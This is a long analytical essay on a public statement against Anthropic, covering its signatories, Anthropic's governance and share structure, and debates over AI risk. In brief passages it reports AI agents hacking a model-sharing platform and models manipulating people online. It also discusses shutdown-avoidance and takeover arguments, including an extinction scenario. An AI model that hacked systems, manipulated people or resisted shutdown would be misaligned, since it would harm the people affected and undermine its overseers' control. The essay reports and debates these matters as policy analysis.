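- **Geoffrey Irving** wrote *AI safety via debate* (2018) with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei when all three worked at OpenAI. They proposed having two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, so that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Irving later became chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. He therefore knows both Amodei's thinking and the state of the evidence unusually well.
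- **Dylan Hadfield-Menell** of MIT, who supervised Casper's doctorate, studied when a machine would let people switch it off. He and his colleagues showed that a machine has more reason to allow it if it is unsure what people want. This work gives him grounds to worry about control, but none for singling out Anthropic.
- **Gretchen Krueger** resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, calling for better decision-making, accountability and transparency there. She also warned that technology companies can weaken their critics by setting them against one another, and a coalition as mixed as this one might appeal to someone who thinks so.
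- **Thomas Dietterich**, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has been more sceptical about runaway AI. In a 2015 article with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, he wrote that an intelligence explosion ran against what researchers knew about the limits of computation. They considered bugs, cyberattacks and misunderstood instructions more pressing.

Much has changed since 2015, and Dietterich may have changed his mind, but the statement did not require him to.

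### Campaigners against superintelligence

Many of the campaigners object mainly to anyone building superintelligence at all. Their organizations had published demands well before the statement appeared.

| Signatories | Organization | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Jason Van Beek | Future of Life Institute | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it |
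| Andrea Miotti, Connor Leahy | ControlAI | No superintelligence for 20 years, while governments build institutions to control it |
| Joep Meindertsma, Maxime Fournes, Holly Elmore | PauseAI groups | A treaty halting the training of the most powerful general AI systems |
| Nate Soares | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | An international agreement limiting AI chips, large training runs and some research |
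| Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie | Center for AI Security (CeSIA), France | International "red lines" that no AI developer or user may cross |

None of these demands is specific to Anthropic. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute had given Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+. But it gave no company better than a D on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very powerful AI under control. Tegmark and Aguirre could therefore consistently consider Anthropic both the best of the large developers and "not a safe AI company".

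This makes it harder to see why they would sign against Anthropic alone. People often asked Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, why she attacked Anthropic when there were worse companies. In *Anthropic delenda est*, written before the statement, she replied that it was perhaps "the most insidious AI company". She argued that Anthropic, like its rivals, was trying to build superintelligence without scientific consensus or public consent, and that it did its own harm by popularizing the idea that superintelligence can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds it.

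Elmore's argument is strongest if Anthropic's reputation brings in people and money that would otherwise have stayed out of the race. Some critics also blame the founders for helping to scale up the early GPT models at OpenAI and then starting a competitor. They argue that each step left the world less time to prepare, and that Anthropic's safety research has not made up for it. The opposite is also possible, though neither view can be tested. Without Anthropic, many of its researchers might have gone to developers that did less safety work, and those developers might have felt less pressure to do any.

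Campaigners disagree about what Anthropic has said. In its June 2026 paper on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic warned that small faults might grow as models build their successors, "until we lose control of them". Fournes, who leads PauseAI's global organization, treated the paper as an admission. In PauseAI's *Anthropic calls for an AI pause over safety concerns*, he describes the developer of the most powerful model as worried about losing control and "now calling for a pause". ControlAI more accurately read the paper as stopping short of such a call. But PauseAI's reading was useful to a group trying to show that a pause is a respectable idea.

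In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports that Tegmark then told Axios the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. By this argument, the companies helped create the competition they now cite as a reason for loosening their rules. The argument applies least to Anthropic, which supported SB 53, though Anthropic also gave voluntary commitments more weight than most companies did.

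### How Anthropic lost trust

Tyler Johnston founded The Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their published promises. In March 2025 the group noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website the voluntary commitments it made to the Biden administration in 2023. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them and would add a section to its site saying so. The episode was minor, but the statement's word "quietly" describes it well.

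Mikhail Samin, the executive director of the AI Governance and Safety Institute, made a much broader case in his late 2025 essay *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, appoints some of its directors. This unusual arrangement is meant to let the company put its mission ahead of profit when the two conflict. According to a summary in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Samin argues that the Trust and the board are weak, opaque and open to influence from investors, that at least one director chosen by the Trust has shown no visible interest in catastrophic risks, and that fundraising and competition shape decisions more than the formal safety rules do.

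Outsiders have trouble testing this, because a board that restrains a company usually does so in private. A Trust that had never blocked anything could be powerless, or it could have had no reason to act. According to McQue's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), critics expect the stock market listing to test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success.

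The summary's most damaging charge concerns severance agreements. Anthropic had asked some departing employees not to criticize the company or reveal that they had agreed to this. It backed off in 2024, after OpenAI drew public criticism for a similar practice. A co-founder said some of the agreements had been unclear. The essay calls that statement "a straightforward lie" and cites former employees who say the clauses were explicit.

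Another dispute involved New York's RAISE Act, a bill on frontier AI. In June 2025 co-founder Jack Clark said Anthropic had taken no position on the bill, but warned that its fines could endanger smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it would cover only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power.

These incidents are better evidence for Casper's charge of dishonesty than the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy are, since a company can sincerely make a promise and later abandon it. But they do not prove that anyone meant to deceive. Clark may have misread the bill, and the co-founder may not have known what each agreement said. People who had already begun to doubt Anthropic, however, were unlikely to keep accepting innocent explanations.

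In February 2026, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within the same week, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). Mrinank Sharma, one of those who quit, had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic and wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Anthropic's change of policy came later that month.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who is not on the first list, said that Anthropic had never done enough to prevent harm to people, despite its reputation. She thought its first policy focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on ordinary failures and misuse. By then, criminals had used Claude in fraud schemes, and hackers had used it to steal data from the Mexican government. People who share her view had little faith in Anthropic even before 2026.

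### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 9 September 2026, Coxon announced in a widely shared post on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Fortune (2026) quoted him as writing of Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

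Coxon's account undercuts the simplest version of the charge that safety is only branding, because he describes colleagues whose fear was real and had become a reason to hurry. This is close to the danger Hendrycks named when he signed. According to Fortune, public resignations of this kind had mostly hurt OpenAI until then, and Anthropic had largely avoided them.

Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company was doing its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making sure it acts as people intend). He also put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, vouched for his sincerity in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), noting that Hubinger had worked on the problem for almost a decade.

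Both sides could use Hubinger's reply. A campaigner like Elmore could argue that a company with no plan for controlling superintelligence should not be trying to build it. Hubinger can answer that the missing plan is a reason for careful people to work on the problem, and that they need access to the most advanced models to do so. His answer cannot support the impression that Anthropic already knows how to build superintelligence safely, and to his credit, he did not try to give that impression.

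Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement and was about to join METR, an independent organization that assesses risks from AI systems. He shares most of the signatories' fears but stressed that the problem is "not about one particular company". OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models had manipulated people online. Benton thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as serious as OpenAI's partly through luck. Neither he nor Coxon is on the first list.

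### What they would accept from Anthropic

Anthropic could partly satisfy the critics who say it broke its word. Samin's distrust, according to his title, depends on the company's governance, so a Trust with firmer powers and more open decisions would answer part of his case. Groups like the Midas Project want companies to keep their published promises, and a binding commitment that Anthropic could not revise under pressure would serve that purpose better than another voluntary policy. Judging from his research, Casper would probably place a high value on honesty and much deeper access for outside auditors.

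Benton's demands are a useful minimum because they do not depend on whether Anthropic is better than its rivals. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving and how close they are to recursive self-improvement. He also wants stricter reporting of incidents and near-misses, and independently checked safety frameworks that meet a minimum standard. He adds that holding progress at its current pace could be a win. Companies that agreed to slow down could currently face antitrust lawsuits, so some of this needs a change in the law.

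Those who oppose superintelligence altogether would welcome such measures but would not be satisfied by them. Amodei's November proposals would not satisfy them either, because he opposes a general pause and the Future of Life Institute's test requires broad scientific agreement and public support first. Anthropic could endorse that test or stop its own work on superintelligence, but it could not meet the test by improving its policies.

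Much of this disagreement is about how hard the technical problem is. Mowshowitz wrote in October that Anthropic looks very good to someone who thinks the problem is hard but solvable with its methods. Being the best available company is not enough for someone who thinks the problem is well beyond those methods.

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique posted on the forum LessWrong eleven days after the statement, shows why that judgement matters. CA23, who writes under a pseudonym, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success gives it influence over policy. But CA23 infers from Anthropic's conduct that it intends to race to the most capable AI it can still control, then pause and use its lead over rivals for alignment research. In CA23's account, Anthropic would then let AI improve itself further and attempt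 a "pivotal act", a decisive step meant to secure the world against dangerous AI. Anthropic has not published such a plan, and CA23 may have inferred too much. The plan would also depend on a lead that CA23 expects to be less than a month, which would give Anthropic only weeks to solve a problem for which, by Hubinger's account, it does not yet have a plan.

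## Oliver Hart and the legal scholars who signed

If Anthropic ever had to choose between pausing and continuing, someone would need the power to decide. Oliver Hart, an economist at Harvard, has spent much of his career studying who holds such powers and why it matters. He shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics with Bengt Holmström for work on contracts. Five lawyers and legal scholars on the first list have worked on related problems: Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig of Harvard, Katharina Pistor of Columbia, Christopher Kutz of Berkeley, and Meetali Jain, whose organization Tech Justice Law sues technology companies.

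Hart, Tribe and Lessig do not seem to have said publicly why they signed, though a remark in an interview or on social media could easily have gone unnoticed. The website of *The MisAnthropic Statement* gives only each signatory's name and title, so the reasons suggested below for these six are inferred from their earlier work, some of which is older than Anthropic.

### Incomplete contracts

Hart's best-known idea starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything. Suppose a carmaker orders car bodies from a supplier for ten years. They can agree on a price and a delivery schedule, but they can't foresee a new safety law that makes the supplier's machines useless in their present form. Somebody then has to decide what to do with the machines. Hart argued, with Sanford Grossman in the 1980s and later with John Moore, that owning an asset means holding the "residual rights of control",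 the right to decide how to use it in every case the contract leaves open.

These rights affect people's behaviour long before anything goes wrong. If the supplier owns the machines, it can demand better terms whenever the carmaker needs a change, and a carmaker that expects this will invest less in the relationship.

The gaps are very large for an AI developer. Nobody in 2023 could have listed the abilities of 2026's models, let alone the right response to each. On Hart's theory, an outsider who wants to predict what Anthropic will do in an unforeseen case should spend less time studying its safety policy and more time studying who can overrule whom.

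In a 1997 paper, Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied the theory to private prisons. A private contractor has a stronger incentive than a public manager to cut costs, including in ways that damage qualities the contract could not specify, such as how guards treat prisoners. How carefully a company tests an AI model is similarly hard to specify. This could make Hart wary of private AI developers in general, but it is no reason to single out Anthropic.

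### Shareholder welfare and a delayed model

In 1970 Milton Friedman argued that a company should make as much money as it legally can and leave good causes to its shareholders. Hart and Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, replied in a 2017 paper, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. Friedman's division of labour works if shareholders can undo a harm as cheaply as the company can avoid it, but often they can't. Many shareholders also care about people other than themselves. Hart and Zingales concluded that managers should pursue what shareholders want overall, including their ethical concerns, and proposed letting shareholders vote on broad policy questions.

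Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI company could delay a new model by six months. The delay would lower the total value of its shares by $10 billion, but it would also remove a 1% chance of the model causing $4 trillion of damage to the public, an expected harm of $40 billion. Managers who look only at the share price will release the model at once, because delay would lower that price and most of the $40 billion in harm would fall on people other than the shareholders. Giving shareholders the extra $10 billion to spend on good causes would not repair the damage.

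Now suppose the shareholders vote on the delay. A woman who owns one millionth of the company would lose $10,000 if the delay passed. Everyone else together would gain about $30 billion, which is the $40 billion of avoided harm less the nearly $10 billion that the other shareholders lose. If her vote decides the matter, she should choose the delay as long as she values a dollar for somebody else at more than one three-millionth of a dollar for herself, as almost anyone does.

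More generally, let C be the cost to all shareholders, H the harm averted, s her share of the company and λ (lambda) the weight she puts on a dollar for others. She votes for the delay if

λ × (H − (1 − s) × C) > s × C.

When her stake is tiny, the right-hand side is close to zero, so she favours the delay whenever H is larger than C. If the delay averted only $5 billion of harm, she would vote against it no matter how generous she was, because it would cost other people more than it saved them.

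Larger owners have more to lose. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports share counts from the prospectus, which imply that each Anthropic co-founder owns about 1.4% of the company. A person with that stake in the invented company would lose $140 million, and would vote for the delay only if they valued a dollar for others at about half a cent or more.

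The result depends heavily on the estimate of risk. Shareholders who put the chance of disaster at 0.1% would expect only $4 billion of harm and vote to release. Shareholders who thought a rival was about to release an equally dangerous model would also vote to release, since the delay would then avert little harm. Anthropic and its critics disagree about these two estimates, and a vote would only measure shareholders' opinions on them.

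### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to its prospectus, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public purpose. This duty gives directors a good deal of freedom. Only shareholders, not people harmed by a model, can sue over how directors strike this balance, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Directors of a public benefit corporation could therefore choose the delay in the example, but their legal duty would not require it.

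The power to choose those directors depends on five classes of shares:

| Class | Held by | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
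| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the co-founders choose them. Even if every public shareholder wanted to delay a model, they would lose by 49.9% to 50.1%. Lichtenberg reports that if the co-founders can't reach a majority among themselves, their share of the vote follows the split among Class A holders. That share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

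Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 as a "purpose trust", which trustees manage for a purpose rather than for the benefit of particular people, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. At first the trust chose one of five directors. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), it has had the right to choose a majority of directors since February 2026, though filling one of its four seats requires additional approval.

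The trust has five seats, and four trustees held office at the time of the IPO: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and fill vacancies themselves. Mowshowitz thought the trust still looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and none of the four became known through work in AI.

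The trust can't order Anthropic to hold back a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust receives advance notice of some major actions, and it can replace directors, who can replace the chief executive. That process could take weeks or months, while the decision to release a model may take days.

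Shortly before the IPO, the trust still had not filled one of its board seats, which had been empty since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post written on 7 October. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie.

The co-founders can also overrule the trust if the employees side with them, as Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus. Before the IPO, the worry had been about investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust under rules that Anthropic had not published. The structure at the IPO thus protects well against investors who want faster profits, but much less well against the co-founders' own mistakes. It therefore does little to reassure people who, like Hendrycks,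 fear the company's sense of mission more than its greed.

Hart's work supports both sides here. He and Zingales wanted shareholders to vote on questions like the delay, but at Anthropic the public's votes can't decide anything the co-founders agree on, so public shareholders can effectively only sell their shares in protest. In a later paper with Eleonora Broccardo, they found that selling is less effective than voting, because less scrupulous investors buy the shares.

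But Hart and Zingales also warned of "amoral drift". A bidder who cares only about profit can buy out a more ethical company, because each small shareholder assumes their own decision won't affect the outcome and takes the better price. The founders' share of Anthropic makes such a takeover nearly impossible. Each co-founder has also promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, so a delay would cost them personally much less than their holdings suggest.

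Bernanke, who won the economics prize in 2022, takes a kinder view of Anthropic than the one in the text Hart signed. In a comment Anthropic published when he joined the trust, he said the company had created "a unique governance structure" to try to make AI's benefits far outweigh its risks. Praise was to be expected from someone accepting a post there, but he has studied how institutions fail under pressure for longer than most AI critics have.

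### What a pledge is worth if the company can rewrite it

In Hart's terms, a voluntary safety policy is a contract in which one party keeps all the residual rights. Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, judges whether it has complied, and can change the text with its board's approval, as it did when it dropped its promise to pause. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on power in AI companies, makes the same objection to the "constitution" that sets out how Claude should behave: "Anthropic writes it, interprets it, enforces it, and can rewrite it tomorrow."

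Such a promise can still be worth something, because a company that breaks it loses trust. The company in the earlier example, whose delay would cost $10 billion, might have promised to delay in just this situation. If breaking its word would drive away customers and staff worth $12 billion, it will keep the promise even if it cares only about money. If the loss would be $3 billion, it will rewrite the promise. The cost of waiting rises as rivals catch up, so a promise of this kind is weakest in a close race.

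The law has made it harder for AI developers to quietly rewrite their safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and, if they materially change one, to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's listing adds some pressure, since investors can sue a public company that misleads them about its policies. A company can still lower its standards openly.

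### Hart and Lessig on OpenAI

Hart had already objected to an AI company's structure in April 2025, when he signed *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from removing its business from its nonprofit parent's control. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Joseph Stiglitz, Stuart Russell and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. *Not For Private Gain* argued that this was a poor substitute for nonprofit control, because directors of such a corporation may weigh the mission against profit and the attorneys general would lose much of their power to enforce the mission.

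The letter is probably the best clue to Hart's reasons for signing the statement. Anthropic has always had the corporate form that the letter described as inadequate, with no nonprofit parent above it. But it also has the trust, which OpenAI's plan lacked, and Hart may think more or less of the trust than other critics do.

Lessig acted as a lawyer in the same dispute. That April he filed a brief for twelve former OpenAI employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that nonprofit control was central to OpenAI's mission. Gretchen Krueger, one of the twelve, is also on the first list.

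Lessig had represented AI workers without charge the year before. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up anonymous ways to report concerns, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. Anthropic's old severance agreements were the kind they objected to, so Lessig had a concrete reason to distrust the company.

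He also disagreed directly with Anthropic over policy. Two weeks after Anthropic asked legislators to narrow SB 1047, the California AI safety bill, he joined Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio in an August 2024 letter supporting it. They called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation and warned against removing its basic measures.

Lessig's academic work on "institutional corruption" suggests another worry. He uses the term for what happens when an institution comes to depend on money that pulls it away from its purpose, even if nobody takes a bribe. Zinner reports that seven companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the IPO, and that five of them already supplied it with chips or computing capacity. Anthropic had also committed to spending roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. The suppliers' new shares carry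 no general votes, but a company with bills of that size needs fast-growing revenue no matter who votes, which makes a long pause very hard to afford.

### Tribe, Pistor, Kutz and Jain

Tribe is best known for his work on the US Constitution, but his early work was on technology. In the late 1960s he directed a National Academy of Sciences panel on how governments should assess new technologies before adopting them. He later argued that technologies change the values by which people judge them, so weighing their benefits and harms by people's current preferences is incomplete. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which shows that he already took the danger seriously but does not explain why he turned against Anthropic.

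Pistor's work applies more directly to Anthropic. In *The Code of Capital* (2019) she argues that lawyers create wealth by placing assets in legal devices such as trusts and corporations, which private parties design and the state enforces. Anthropic's five share classes are an elaborate example. She and the economist Chenggang Xu had earlier extended the idea of incomplete contracts to statutes. They reasoned that lawmakers can't foresee every case either, so someone must have the power to fill the gaps. Courts usually act after the harm, while regulators can act before it. Pistor and Xu preferred regulators where the harm could be great and the dangerous conduct was fairly easy to identify in advance. Anthropic has tried to limit when officials may step in before a catastrophe, which conflicts with this view.

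Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000) is about responsibility for what groups do. One of its examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden, where the city would have burned even if any one member of the bomber crews had not taken part. Kutz argues that people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, even if their own part made no difference. On this principle, Anthropic can't excuse itself by saying that others would build dangerous AI anyway, though it can still claim that its participation makes the outcome better. The principle applies equally to OpenAI and Google.

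Jain came to the subject as a lawyer for people whom chatbots have allegedly harmed. Her organization helped bring the 2024 lawsuit against Character.AI over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had grown attached to one of its chatbots, and later cases against OpenAI over suicides. The families accuse the companies of knowingly releasing dangerous products. This work probably makes her impatient with companies that market themselves as safe, but none of these cases is against Anthropic, and they concern more immediate harms than recursive self-improvement.

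### Whether Anthropic is better bound than its rivals

Anthropic can fairly answer that most of its rivals have nothing like the trust. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through special shares, Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Google's parent the same way, and no outside body chooses directors at either company. Elon Musk's xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls Anthropic's arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we’ve seen" and the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

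OpenAI is the closer comparison. According to an academic paper that Fortune (2026) described in June, Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's, although a supermajority of investors held a termination power. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation kept the right to appoint and remove every director of the business after the restructuring, which Hart had opposed in its original form. OpenAI also signed an agreement with California's attorney general that gives the foundation's safety committee explicit authority to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Frazier found no equally clear rule in Anthropic's prospectus about who has the final say on a release.

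By Hart's standard, this counts against Anthropic, because an explicit right to veto decisions is worth more than a general right to choose the people who might veto them. OpenAI also can't change its agreement with the state on its own. However, OpenAI's arrangement has a weakness, since many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they supervise. On paper, Anthropic is more constrained than Meta, Google or xAI, but probably not more than OpenAI.

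Formal rights can also fail when someone uses them. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft. Hart and Moore's theory helps explain why. Nobody can own employees, so control over a company's assets gives power over its staff only while they need those assets to do their work. Microsoft had offered OpenAI's staff a place to continue theirs. Anthropic's trustees would face the same problem if they tried to remove a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep, and Anthropic's staff also have votes.

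## Steven Pinker, the scientists and the authors who signed

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist known for his books on language, violence and progress, is listed first on the statement's website. He has argued for years that AI is much less alarming than Anthropic says. The reasons below for his signing are inferences from his writing, and he may have given his own elsewhere.

### Pinker's case against AI doom

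Pinker made his main argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he says that people who expect AI to take over are confusing intelligence with motivation. Intelligence, in his view, is the ability to work out how to reach a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal. The two seem to go together because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both in humans. Engineers choose what an AI is for, so a more intelligent machine need not want to rule anybody. One commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* recalls Pinker complaining that people worried about AI project a "will to power" onto software.

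He also attacked the best-known story of an AI that does harm without malice, in which a machine told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Pinker thinks the story contradicts itself. In it, engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine foolishly put it in charge of the world untested, and a machine that can outwit all of humanity can't understand what its makers meant. He argued that real engineers build things gradually and test them as they go.

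The usual reply is that a machine can be dangerous without a lust for power. Whatever its goal, it can do more to achieve it with extra resources and nothing once it is switched off, so it has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The machine might also understand its makers' intentions without caring about them. Pinker's premise can also support the worry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from a very similar idea, that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and concludes that nobody can assume a superintelligent machine will have good goals.

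In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Alexander had helped write AI 2027, a 2025 forecast with an ending in which AI exterminates humanity. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates a spectator sport. He stood by his view that most "doomer scenarios are preposterous". He argued that people wrongly treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can grow until it amounts to omniscience. In his view any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

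In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answered that his argument needs no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of humans. He listed occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when Pinker had doubted that AI would improve much. One example in the 2022 exchange was that models failed to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do that, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander also cited studies in which mental abilities correlate across animal species, and he sees the same pattern across generations of AI models.

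Alexander clearly has the stronger argument about capabilities. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss, because a new drug or weapon, unlike a mathematical proof, usually needs a laboratory. Pinker's failed forecasts also don't settle whether a more capable system would act against its makers, which is the two men's main disagreement.

Pinker remained critical of the doomsayers after signing the statement. Five days after it appeared, he published a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). He opens it by ridiculing the ending of AI 2027, in which an AI builds factories and solar panels around the remaining humans, then releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030. He notes that Alexander has put the probability of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Four days after publishing the essay, Pinker was a guest on Michael Shermer's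 podcast. The description of the episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), raises the question of where such precise-sounding estimates come from.

But the subtitle of the November essay distinguishes "AI safety" from "AI doom", which suggests a reason to sign. Pinker's confidence in AI depends on engineers who proceed gradually and test what they build. A company that hurries to build self-improving AI and loosens its own safety rules undermines that confidence, even for someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy.

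Pinker also dislikes some of the thinking around Anthropic. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a blog post, quotes his complaint that parts of the effective altruism movement had moved from preventing malaria to "seeding the galaxy with supercomputers" that would host trillions of uploaded minds. Hendrycks has the same vision in mind when he warns about AI companies and "the greater good", though he takes extinction far more seriously than Pinker does. Pinker told Alexander that he still supports effective altruism in its original, lower-case form.

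His latest book may also be relevant. It is about common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. People who privately doubt Anthropic may each think they are nearly alone. A public list of names shows them that they aren't, and it is more convincing when the first signatory is famous and not a usual critic of the company.

### Insincere or reckless

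The statement attributes the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic, so Pinker could sign it without believing the warning himself. The text invites the argument that Anthropic is either misleading people about a danger it doesn't believe in or knowingly rushing towards a catastrophe. Doubters would probably choose the first explanation and safety researchers the second, but both can sign the same sentence without settling which is right.

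Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really telling the public that their own work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment. He also argues that the warnings distract from the damage AI is already doing.

The evidence suggests that the fear is genuine, contrary to his view. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to a 62-page record of a conversation from October 2013 in which Dario Amodei discussed the risk from superintelligence. Amodei didn't work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI developers could learn to cooperate on safety. People who aren't selling AI also worry. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics,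 in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

All this is strong evidence that Amodei's fear came before his company. It is weaker evidence about how Anthropic uses that fear now, because a company can believe a warning and still profit from repeating it. When Coxon resigned in September, a company spokesperson told City AM that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable way" for developers to pace their releases together. That may be sincere, but Anthropic wouldn't have to change anything until its rivals agreed.

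The second branch leaves out Anthropic's argument about rivals, that its participation makes AI less dangerous. A commenter on a technology forum, kouteiheika, quotes a passage in which Anthropic denies that it suffers from cognitive dissonance and calls its position "a calculated bet".

Some made-up numbers show how the bet could work. If Anthropic stays out, a rival builds self-improving AI first, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If Anthropic takes part, it has a 30% chance of getting there first, and its greater care reduces the chance of catastrophe in that case to 10%. The overall risk is then

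0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%.

Anthropic could publicly warn of a 17% chance of catastrophe and still be right to take part, because the risk would be higher without it. But an extra competitor may also make everyone hurry. If that adds five percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total becomes

0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 25% = 22%,

and Anthropic has made things worse. More generally, taking part lowers the risk only if

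s < p × (r − a),

where s is the danger that the extra competition adds, p is Anthropic's chance of being first, r is the risk if a rival wins and a is the risk if Anthropic does. With the figures above, the bet fails once competition adds more than three points.

Nobody knows the real values. Benton, the former Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, so s is probably not zero. The weakened pledges bear on a. If Anthropic becomes no more careful than its rivals, the right-hand side falls to zero and its participation can only add to the danger. So the statement does not show that Anthropic contradicts itself, but the company's critics can reasonably ask for evidence that it is still as careful as the bet requires.

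Someone like Pinker, who thinks the risk of extinction is tiny whoever builds the technology, could also believe that Anthropic is sincere but mistaken. He could still accept the first sentence as accurate, but "reckless" is harder to explain. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on for their criminal law, people act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Someone who fires a gun they wrongly think is loaded shows terrible judgement but puts nobody in danger of being shot.

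The statement, however, calls an "attempt to amass power" "reckless". Its first sentence mentions two dangers, that AI could concentrate power and that it could escape human control, and someone who doubts the second needs to accept only the first. A person can believe that machines will never want to rule the world and still not want a single company to control the most capable ones.

### Gary Marcus

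Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, has long argued that language models are less capable than their makers claim. Dellinger (2026) reports in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* that Marcus said on X, after signing, that his concerns were not limited to Anthropic. His comment explains why he worries about AI companies more than why he signed a statement against this one.

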